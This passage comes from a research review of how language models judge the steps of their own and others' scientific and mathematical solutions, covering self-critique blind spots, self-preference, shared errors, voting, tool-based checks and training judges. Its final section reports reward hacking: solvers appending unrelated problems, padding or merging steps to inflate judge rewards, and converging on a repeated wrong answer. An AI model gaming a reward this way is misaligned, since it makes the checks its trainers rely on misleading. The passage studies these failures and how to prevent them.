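g + (1 − g) × m.

If every knowledge error in LSR-Ben were such a gap and *m* were 20%, a self-critic would miss 55% of first errors in biology and 30% in chemistry.

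The evidence on error classes partly fits this picture. Ai and colleagues found that both models they examined often detected calculation errors but seldom knowledge errors. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, also found that most judges were best at recognising calculation errors. In LSR-Ben, however, the best language models on average missed computational errors more often than knowledge errors, perhaps because they didn't redo the calculations.

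### GPT-4 on puzzles

An influential early test used puzzles whose answers a program can check with certainty. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four tasks. In Game of 24, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points had the same colour. In Blocksworld, it had to plan how to rearrange stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld was the same task in disguised wording.

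GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in a separate request. If it rejected the answer, it tried again using all the earlier attempts and critiques, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a program that never made mistakes judged the answers instead. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Program: right or wrong only | Program: names first error | Program: 15 fresh attempts, no feedback |
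|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique lowered three of the four scores and raised the one for Blocksworld, while the program raised all four. With 100 problems per task, the drops from 5 to 3 and from 4 to 0 could be due to chance, but the drop in graph colouring is too large for that.

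These results support the shared-gap argument less than they seem to. Under that argument, the judge should accept wrong answers, but in a separate test of its verdicts on graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted only 25 of 382 wrong answers. It also rejected 113 of 118 correct ones, and its critiques often cited links that didn't exist. In Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans. The harm in these two tasks came from false alarms, which led GPT-4 to replace good answers with worse ones.

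Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of a critique matters little, because GPT-4 did about as well when it simply tried again until the program accepted an answer. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87.

### The same error as one's own and as another's

To separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two places. In one condition, the error was part of the model's own unfinished reply, which it then had to continue. In the other, the error was in the user's message. The *blind spot* is

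1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message),

where success means reaching the right final answer. A blind spot of 0 means that the error's place makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from the error in its own reply.

The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. Both of PANEL's models were among those tested. Llama-3.1-8B had blind spots of 83% to 97% on three sets of problems, and Llama-3.3-70B had 32% to 69%. Missing knowledge can't explain these gaps, because the models corrected the same errors when they appeared in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%.

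Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show writers correcting their own mistakes. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that earlier work had not formally explained why writing an error makes a model less able to detect it.

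PANEL may largely avoid this problem. It prompts for each critique separately, so the judge probably receives the step as text to assess rather than as part of its own unfinished reply. That would be an advantage over relying on a solver to detect its mistakes as it writes.

But Tsui had planted most of these errors. When the models had made a mathematical or factual error themselves and left it uncorrected, moving it to the user's message led them to correct it in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. The shared-gap argument predicts this, although the models may have had the knowledge and failed to use it. They also had no instruction to look for errors, so PANEL's judge might catch more.

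### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, which generate long reasoning before answering, have little or no blind spot. Tsui tested a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Its blind spot was 11% on the easiest problems and slightly negative on the other two sets, so on those two it recovered a little more often from errors in its own reply than from errors presented as someone else's.

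Qwen3 and DeepSeek models often check their work as they solve a problem. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of those from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with only 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A separate round of self-critique can add less when the model has already looked for its own mistakes.

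Some corrections may not appear in the written steps. In an example from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the researchers inserted "3 + 4 = 6" into a model's reasoning. The reasoning then reached a wrong total of $20, but the model's final answer was the correct $18. A judge would be right to reject the false sum, even though the final answer didn't depend on it.

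Lu and colleagues measured the value of a separate check as the *verifier gain*:

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct.

The gain from using a judge is an estimate of how much a solver's accuracy would rise if it kept trying until the judge accepted a solution. If the solver is right half the time and 60% of the solutions the judge accepts are right, the gain is 10 points. Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, including GPQA, models gained least from judging themselves and most from a judge in a different model family. Reasoning training made the Qwen models better at judging other families' solutions but more likely to accept their own wrong ones.

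Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than on science questions. Checking a completed Sudoku is far easier than solving one, whereas checking a GPQA answer takes much the same knowledge as finding it. The study covers only whole solutions and models of up to 72 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to single steps or to the best current models.

### Self-preference

A judge shows *self-preference* if it treats its own work more favourably than equally good work by another model. Lu and colleagues found a related pattern between different models. The more alike the solver's and judge's solutions were, the more wrong solutions the judge accepted. The judge may have accepted them because it would have made the same mistake or because it favours a familiar style of reasoning, and the correlation doesn't show which.

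He et al. compared self-critique with critique of other models' work on DeltaBench, which has 1,236 long solutions, 154 of them in physics, chemistry and biology. All three reasoning models they compared did worse on their own solutions than on other models', and DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower. Self-preference may not be the reason, because the solutions contained different errors, and DeepSeek-R1's may be harder for any judge to find. Calculation errors, the easiest kind to detect, made up 3.1% of its errors and 17.9% of those by QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the other solvers. Having all the judges assess the same solutions would separate the two explanations.

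ProJudgeBench seems to show the opposite. Ai and colleagues found that InternVL models, which read both text and images, judged solutions from their own family more accurately than those from other families. They suggest that shared training and reasoning styles help a judge follow the work. But accuracy over all steps can hide missed errors, as in this invented example with 80 correct steps and 20 wrong ones.

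| Solutions from | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another family | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74% |
| The judge's own family | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% |

The judge in the second row is more accurate only because it accepts more steps, both correct and incorrect, as a judge with self-preference would. Separate figures for missed errors and false alarms would show whether self-preference is the cause. The judges also had the correct final answer, which could reveal errors that a self-critic would share with the solver.

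In the same comparison, small judges failed on the work of large solvers. GPT-4o correctly judged 84.31% of the steps written by MiniCPM-V-2.6, a model with 8 billion parameters, while MiniCPM correctly judged only 15.69% of GPT-4o's. But MiniCPM's accuracy across the whole benchmark was just 23.3%, far below what it would have scored by accepting every step. It seems to have been a poor judge of any model's work, perhaps because it couldn't produce the required format. The 84.31% and 15.69% figures also add up to exactly 100%, which may be a coincidence or a sign of a calculation error.

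### Errors that different models share

A judge from another company can make the same mistake as the solver. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

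Some of this agreement arises because almost every model tends to choose certain wrong options. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, and corrected for this effect by estimating how likely the other models were to choose each option. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 among the pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 among the least similar pairs. A judge that writes differently from the solver is therefore less likely to share its errors, but some overlap remains.

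Asking more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often agreed on the same wrong answer.

### PANEL with a larger judge

The shared-gap argument suggests that a small solver would benefit from a judge that knows more. Li and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B critiques from Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows how many of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions the 8B model answered correctly.

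| The solver chooses between | No critiques | Critiques by the 8B model | Critiques by the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate steps | 66 (33.3%) | 77 (38.9%) | 64 (32.3%) |
| Whole solutions | 60 (30.3%) | About 64 (32.5%) | 70 (35.4%) |

The larger judge gave better results when judging whole solutions but worse when judging steps. Li and colleagues conclude that self-critique is more effective for steps, which would be surprising because the 70B model answers about twice as many of these questions correctly by itself.

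Chance could explain the reversal. The larger judge did 13 questions worse with steps and 6 better with whole solutions, a swing of 19. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 9.5 questions for the difference with steps and about 13 for the swing. The shared questions probably lower both standard errors somewhat, but Li and colleagues report no repeated runs. When choosing steps on the 45 AIME problems, the solver got two right with either judge. Chen's finding that critiques help more when the judge is much stronger than the solver points the other way, though it rests on doubtful baselines.

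If the reversal is real, the 70B judge may have accepted nearly every step. Its critiques would then have been mostly empty and changed few of the solver's choices, which fits the similar scores of 64 and 66. The same model rarely reported errors in LSR-Ben. With whole solutions, it could have worked out its own answer and compared it with the solver's, which isn't possible when a solution has only one step.

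Another possibility is that the larger judge favoured methods the small solver couldn't carry out. A sound first step in a difficult derivation doesn't help a solver that will get the rest wrong. The 8B judge might have objected to that step for a bad reason and steered the solver towards a simpler method. This problem doesn't arise when judging whole solutions, because the solver has already finished them.

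A less likely explanation is that the small model couldn't understand the larger one's critiques, since they seem to have helped it choose between whole solutions. Counting the empty critiques would test the first explanation, and repeating the runs would show whether the reversal is real.

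## Ways to make the verdicts more reliable

### Solving the problem before judging it

A judge that works out the answer itself before reading a solution has its own figure to compare with the solver's. Suppose a 60-watt lamp runs for 5 minutes, and a solver writes, "Energy is power times time, so the lamp uses 60 × 5 = 300 joules." The formula and the multiplication are both right, so a judge may accept the step. But a watt is one joule per second, so the time should be 300 seconds and the energy 18,000 joules.

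Ai and colleagues trained three small models as judges. During training, each judge switched at random between marking a solution directly and writing its own solution before marking. The training set, ProJudge-173k, contains about 173,000 marked solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4o supplied the marks, either by inserting known errors into correct solutions or by assessing solutions that other models had written.

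The table shows the percentage of step verdicts that were correct. In each cell, the first number covers all of ProJudgeBench and the second covers only problems from OlympicArena, a competition set that was not in the training data.

| Judge | Untrained | Ordinary training | Training that includes solving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 25.58 / 22.33 | 83.37 / 81.71 | 84.50 / 85.07 |
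| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11.47 / 11.92 | 80.57 / 80.38 | 81.29 / 81.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.65 / 38.25 | 81.91 / 77.88 | 83.72 / 82.67 |

Ordinary training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Solving the problem first added 1.1 points for the InternVL model and less than 2 for the others. But the untrained models scored far below the 78.4% that a judge would get by accepting every step, so part of the gain from ordinary training only brought them up to that baseline. The InternVL model finished 6.1 points above the baseline, and solving first contributed about a fifth of that lead. Solving first helped more on the unfamiliar OlympicArena problems, adding 3.4 points for InternVL and 4.8 for the larger Qwen model.

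These judges knew the correct final answer when they wrote their solutions. A self-critic doesn't, and if it again forgets to convert minutes to seconds, its own solution will wrongly confirm the 300 joules. Thinking before replying also helped judges in LSR-Ben, which had no answer key, so knowing the answer isn't essential. This approach requires one extra solution per problem, which a judge could reuse for every step.

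### Training a model to critique its own steps

*Stepwise Think-Critique*, which appeared in December 2025, trains one model to write a critique after each of its own steps. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and solves mathematics problems. It first imitated 5,056 examples with critiques by GPT-5, and then went through reinforcement learning with three rewards:

- The solution earns 1 if its final answer is right.
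- The critiques earn 1 if the last verdict matches the truth, whether that means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.
- The output earns a small reward for having the correct form.

If the model answered 300 joules to the lamp problem and then called its answer incorrect, the solution would earn a reward of 0 and the critiques a reward of 1. The critique reward changes only how the model writes critiques, so the model can't earn it by changing its answer. This scheme needs an answer key but no step labels. The researchers expected that learning to judge the final answer would also improve the earlier verdicts.

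It did, as the table shows. The last column comes from the paper's counts of accepted and rejected steps.

| Training | Wrong steps rejected | Correct steps accepted | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 31.1% | 94.3% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 31.6% | 93.9% | 57% |
| Reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 57.3% | 85.1% | 49% |

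The critique reward nearly doubled the share of errors the model caught. The harmonic mean of the first two columns, averaged over five benchmarks, rose from 46.4 to 67.4. But the model also rejected many more correct steps, and because only about a fifth of all steps were wrong, half of the steps it rejected were correct.

Even that may be optimistic, because the labels treated as correct came from GPT-5-mini. When Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled the steps from one benchmark, it marked 10.1% of them wrong, whereas GPT-5-mini had marked 19.2% wrong. By Claude's labels, only about 27% of the trained model's objections on that benchmark were right.

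Writing critiques also didn't make the solver more accurate. It got 48.4% of problems right with them and 48.5% when the prompt told it to leave them out. The critiques made the output about 44% longer, and their benefit is to readers who want to know where a solution went wrong. The method has not been tested on science problems, and one published failure is discouraging because the model accepted its own statement that 3 megaparsecs equal 3,000 parsecs, when they equal 3 million.

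Training can also reward critiques that lead to correct solutions. In *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a model write several revised solutions after each critique. The critique's reward was the fraction of these that reached the right answer, minus 1 if hand-written rules detected a made-up claim. A specific critique such as "the time must be in seconds" therefore gets a higher reward than a vague complaint, unless the model would have corrected the mistake anyway, in which case both get the same reward.

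Bao and colleagues also found a difficulty specific to self-critique. When they trained a model in rounds on examples of critiques, each new version was better at criticising its predecessor's solutions than its own. For Qwen2.5-7B, the third version scored 32.5% on the second version's solutions and 24.8% on its own. The other two versions did even worse on the third version's solutions, so the errors that remained after training were probably harder for any judge to find. The lower score therefore need not mean that the model missed errors because they were its own. In response to the difficulty, Bao and colleagues had the model practise on its current solutions instead of old ones.

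Both methods were tested only on mathematics. For other subjects, researchers can train a separate judge, as Zeng and colleagues did with VersaPRM. Models wrote and labelled its training solutions, so adding subjects is easy. But VersaPRM also learns the labelling model's mistakes, and its accuracy in LSR-Ben varied widely between sciences.

### Asking several times and taking a vote

Another remedy is to have the same judge assess a step several times and use the most common verdict. If the judge is right with probability *p* each time, and its mistakes are independent, then the majority of three verdicts is right with probability

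3p²(1 − p) + p³.

Taking the majority of three independent verdicts corrects occasional slips but reinforces a consistent mistake. If each verdict is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. If each is right less than half the time, voting makes the result worse. For example, a model might wrongly conclude in 95 of 100 attempts that a molecule keeps its R form when azide replaces the bromine. A single verdict is then right 5% of the time, and a majority of three is right 0.7% of the time.

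Rahman and colleagues used voting to produce training labels for ScalePRM. Qwen3-32B checked eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, 16 times per solution, without seeing the answer. The majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, they then randomly picked one check that agreed with the majority on every step, and trained a smaller judge to imitate the selected checks. The labeling takes about a million checks but is done only once, and the trained judge then needs a single pass over each solution.

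To test the labels, the researchers marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. A single check agreed with them on 76% of steps and the vote on 89%. This is a large improvement, but if the checks made independent mistakes and each was right 76% of the time, a majority of 16 would be right nearly 99% of the time.

Mistakes shared across checks could explain the shortfall. Suppose the judge always gets 11% of the steps wrong and is right 85% of the time on the rest. A single check would then be right 0.89 × 0.85 = 76% of the time. Voting over repeated checks would raise this to about 89%, because it would correct nearly all the occasional mistakes but none of the constant ones. Real errors surely don't divide this neatly, and some of the disagreements may be the researchers' own errors. Still, based on these figures, asking the judge another hundred times would probably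 gain very little.

Better labels also produced a better judge. On ProcessBench, the F1 score rose from 63.9 to 67.5 for the judge without rationales and from 59.8 to 65.7 for the judge with them. In one version of the experiment, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct checked its own solutions and also served as the base model for the trained judge. Voting raised that judge's score from 61.8 to 65.1, so repeated self-critique can improve a model's verdicts without help from a stronger model, at least in mathematics.

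Rahman and colleagues also tried having the judge criticise its first check, then merge the check and the critique into a revised check. This takes three passes instead of 16. It raised the score of the judge without rationales to 65.8, about half the gain from voting.

### Checking with tools

If a model has learned a false fact, a database might supply the true one, which voting can't do. Zhao and colleagues (June 2026) trained Sci-PRM on 17,818 science solutions in which models could search the web or run Python programs. The programs could use specialist packages such as RDKit, which analyses molecules, and Biopython, which processes genetic sequences.

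The paper reports 86,314 labelled steps, but its table of subjects adds up to 72,144. The difference of 14,170 is exactly the number of chemistry steps, so the larger figure probably counts those twice.

The labels came from two automatic checks:

1. A step failed if its search returned nothing, or if its program crashed or ran for more than 300 seconds.
2. Each remaining step passed only if enough of a model's completions from it reached the known answer.

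The first check detects technical failures but not scientific ones, so it misses a program that wrongly calculates 60 × 5 for the lamp but runs without an error. The second check measures reachability rather than truth, though it may catch this mistake.

The researchers report that GPT-5-Mini is much worse at judging steps that use tools than steps that don't. Its F1 score was 0.534 on steps with tools and 0.829 on steps without them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted steps that are correct and the share of correct steps that the judge accepts.

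Most of this gap comes from the difference in how many steps are correct. The researchers labeled only 27% of the tool steps correct, compared with 78% of the ordinary ones, and this F1 score is higher when most steps are correct. The table also shows the shares of correct steps accepted and wrong steps rejected, calculated from the paper's detailed results. Sci-PRM is a trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B.

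| Judge | F1: tool steps | F1: ordinary steps | Tool steps: correct accepted / wrong rejected | Ordinary steps: correct accepted / wrong rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.534 | 0.829 | 64% / 72% | 77% / 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.496 | 0.769 | 88% / 38% | 71% / 52% |
| Sci-PRM | 0.562 | 0.833 | 67% / 73% | 78% / 68% |
| Accepting every step | 0.428 | 0.874 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

A judge that accepted everything would have an even larger gap than GPT-5-Mini, and on ordinary steps it would beat both GPT-5-Mini and Sci-PRM. GPT-5-Mini accepted fewer of the correct tool steps but rejected slightly more of the wrong ones. It is only somewhat worse at judging tool steps. The clearest result in the table is that training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rejection rate for wrong tool steps from 38% to 73%.

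Sci-PRM predicts whether a step is sound without running any tools. It was trained on solutions in which the tools had run. The researchers chose this design for speed. On tool steps from a set of protein and molecule problems, running the code took 283 seconds on average, mostly spent waiting for remote databases, while Sci-PRM took 0.76 seconds.

The faster method, Sci-PRM, is also less accurate than running the code. Qwen3-VL-8B judged 51% of these steps correctly by itself and 86% when it could run the code (the paper's text gives 81%), while Sci-PRM judged 76% correctly. Since about 75% of the steps are wrong, rejecting every step would be nearly as accurate as Sci-PRM. Running the code did clearly better, but it had an advantage because the researchers had automatically labeled a step "wrong" if its code crashed.

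Telling real scientific papers from invented ones is another task where looking something up would help. When the researchers tested judges on this task using search results, GPT-5-Mini rejected 87% of the invented papers but accepted only 18% of the real ones, while Sci-PRM rejected 88% and accepted 54%. A judge can't be expected to remember every paper, so checking the title and identifier in a catalogue would be a more direct test.

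### Giving the judge a reference solution

A judge is more likely to notice the missing conversion to seconds if it has a correct solution beside the one it's assessing. Jaiswal and colleagues gave GPT-4o such a reference when it looked for the first error in a small model's physics solution. If the error was in step *e* of a solution with *n* steps, the solver's reward was

r = e / (n + 1),

and a solution without errors earned 1. The braking-car solution at the start of this report goes wrong in step 3 of 4, so it would earn 3/5 = 0.6. Going wrong in step 1 would earn only 0.2. The solver gains something by reasoning correctly for longer, even before it can solve the whole problem.

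GPT-4o, a different and much larger model than the solver, uses a reference to find the errors, so this is no longer self-critique. The researchers chose this setup because models with fewer than 4 billion parameters judge their own work unreliably. The method needs a reference, so it can train a solver only on problems that have already been solved. After training, the solver works alone.

The trained solvers got more answers right but still misapplied concepts. On one benchmark, calculation errors fell from 55.0% to 27.5% of the smallest Llama model's wrong answers, while misapplied concepts appeared in 43% to 69% of the four models' wrong answers after training. That share rose for two of the models, perhaps partly because training had removed the easier errors.

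A reference can also mislead the judge. GPT-4o had to find the first step that deviated from the reference, but many physics problems have several valid solutions. A solver might find the speed of a falling stone from energy conservation where the reference uses the equations of motion. A judge that followed its instructions too literally would reject the first line of the solver's answer. Jaiswal and colleagues also warn that if GPT-4o consistently misclassified an error, the accuracy figures wouldn't reveal it.

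In the ScalePRM experiments, a judge given only the final answer tended to pass flawed steps when a solution's result was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong. Still, a judge trained on labels from a single check had an F1 score of 66.4 when the check used the answer, compared with 63.9 when it didn't. Labels from sixteen checks without the answer did slightly better, at 67.5, so extra computation can make up for a missing answer key.

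### Using verdicts as a training reward

Jaiswal and colleagues' reward depends on a verdict, as does any method that trains a solver to write steps a judge accepts. An ordinary solver's mistakes don't depend on the judge, but this training favours whatever earns the reward, including mistakes the judge misses. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Rahman and colleagues saw three forms of it when they trained a mathematics solver with the verdicts of ScalePRM judges:

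- **Added problems.** The solver attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated one that it could solve. The judges assessed the appended problem and gave full marks. Within 50 to 100 training updates, both step-by-step judges were giving nearly every solution the maximum reward, while the solver's accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.
- **Extra steps.** When 40% of the reward came from the share of steps marked correct, the solver split simple operations into many steps. It had solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 updates, and used 39 after 270.
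- **A single step.** When the reward for each step was divided by the number of steps, the solver put its whole solution into one.

The lamp solution shows how adding steps can raise the reward. If the solver writes the formula in one step and the wrong calculation in another, half of its steps are correct, and this part of the reward is 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2. If it also restates the power and the time in separate steps, three of its four steps are correct, and this part of the reward rises to 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3, even though the answer is still 300 joules.

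Simple rules prevented the worst of this. The researchers gave no reward unless the solution contained exactly one answer and nothing after it, and they based the reward on the judge's final verdict instead of counting steps. With these rules, the solver trained by the rationale-writing judge averaged 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for one trained with rewards from the answer key. An imperfect judge can therefore train a solver well if the solver can't easily exploit the judge's mistakes.

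Voting was a poor substitute for a trained judge here. When the researchers rewarded the solver for matching the most common answer among its own 16 solutions, it improved at first, but after 150 updates it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Mistakes shared across solutions make a vote less reliable, and this training rewarded the solver for repeating them.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the judge's accuracy also matters for medical and science questions. The judges marked whole answers against a list of criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of reference judges on 76–82% of its decisions, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the marks it gave rose sharply during training, but the panel's marks for the same answers improved much less and then levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two sets of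 marks stayed close.

When a judge's verdicts are used to train a solver, misses are more dangerous than false alarms. A false alarm withholds a deserved reward, which slows learning. A miss rewards a wrong step, so the solver learns to write more steps like it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested seven deliberately damaged judges on a task where a program could check the reasoning exactly, and found that solvers learned to exploit judges that accepted too much. Many of the weaker judges in LSR-Ben and Hard2Verify also accepted too much.

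The harm from a miss also depends on how often the solver already exploits it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) varied the initial share of exploits while keeping the judge's acceptance rate at two thirds. Acceptance and correctness rose together when the share was 10%, but at 50%, correctness fell throughout while acceptance rose. A judge that looks adequate on one solver's work could therefore do harm when used to train another.

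A solver that judges itself could cheat by approving everything it writes. *Stepwise Think-Critique* avoids this by comparing the last verdict with the answer key, and its researchers saw no sign of reward hacking. The trained model rejected 21% of its final answers, although 29% were wrong. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the solver for each step that its own critiques approved. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 1.2 points, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell by 0.5 points, so they didn't count this as a reliable gain.

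Zhao and colleagues got better results when they used Sci-PRM as the reward for a science solver. The table compares Sci-PRM with a reward model they trained on the same data to judge only final answers.

| Benchmark | Reward for the final answer | Reward from Sci-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Biology laboratory procedures | 68.74 | 69.63 |
| Chemistry | 65.18 | 68.90 |
| Proteins and molecules | 40.23 | 54.62 |

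The gain is large only for proteins and molecules, a subject where Sci-PRM was trained on 5,000 solutions from the same source as the test. All three benchmarks score answers rather than steps, so they show that the solver improved, but not whether its steps became sounder or only received higher scores from Sci-PRM.
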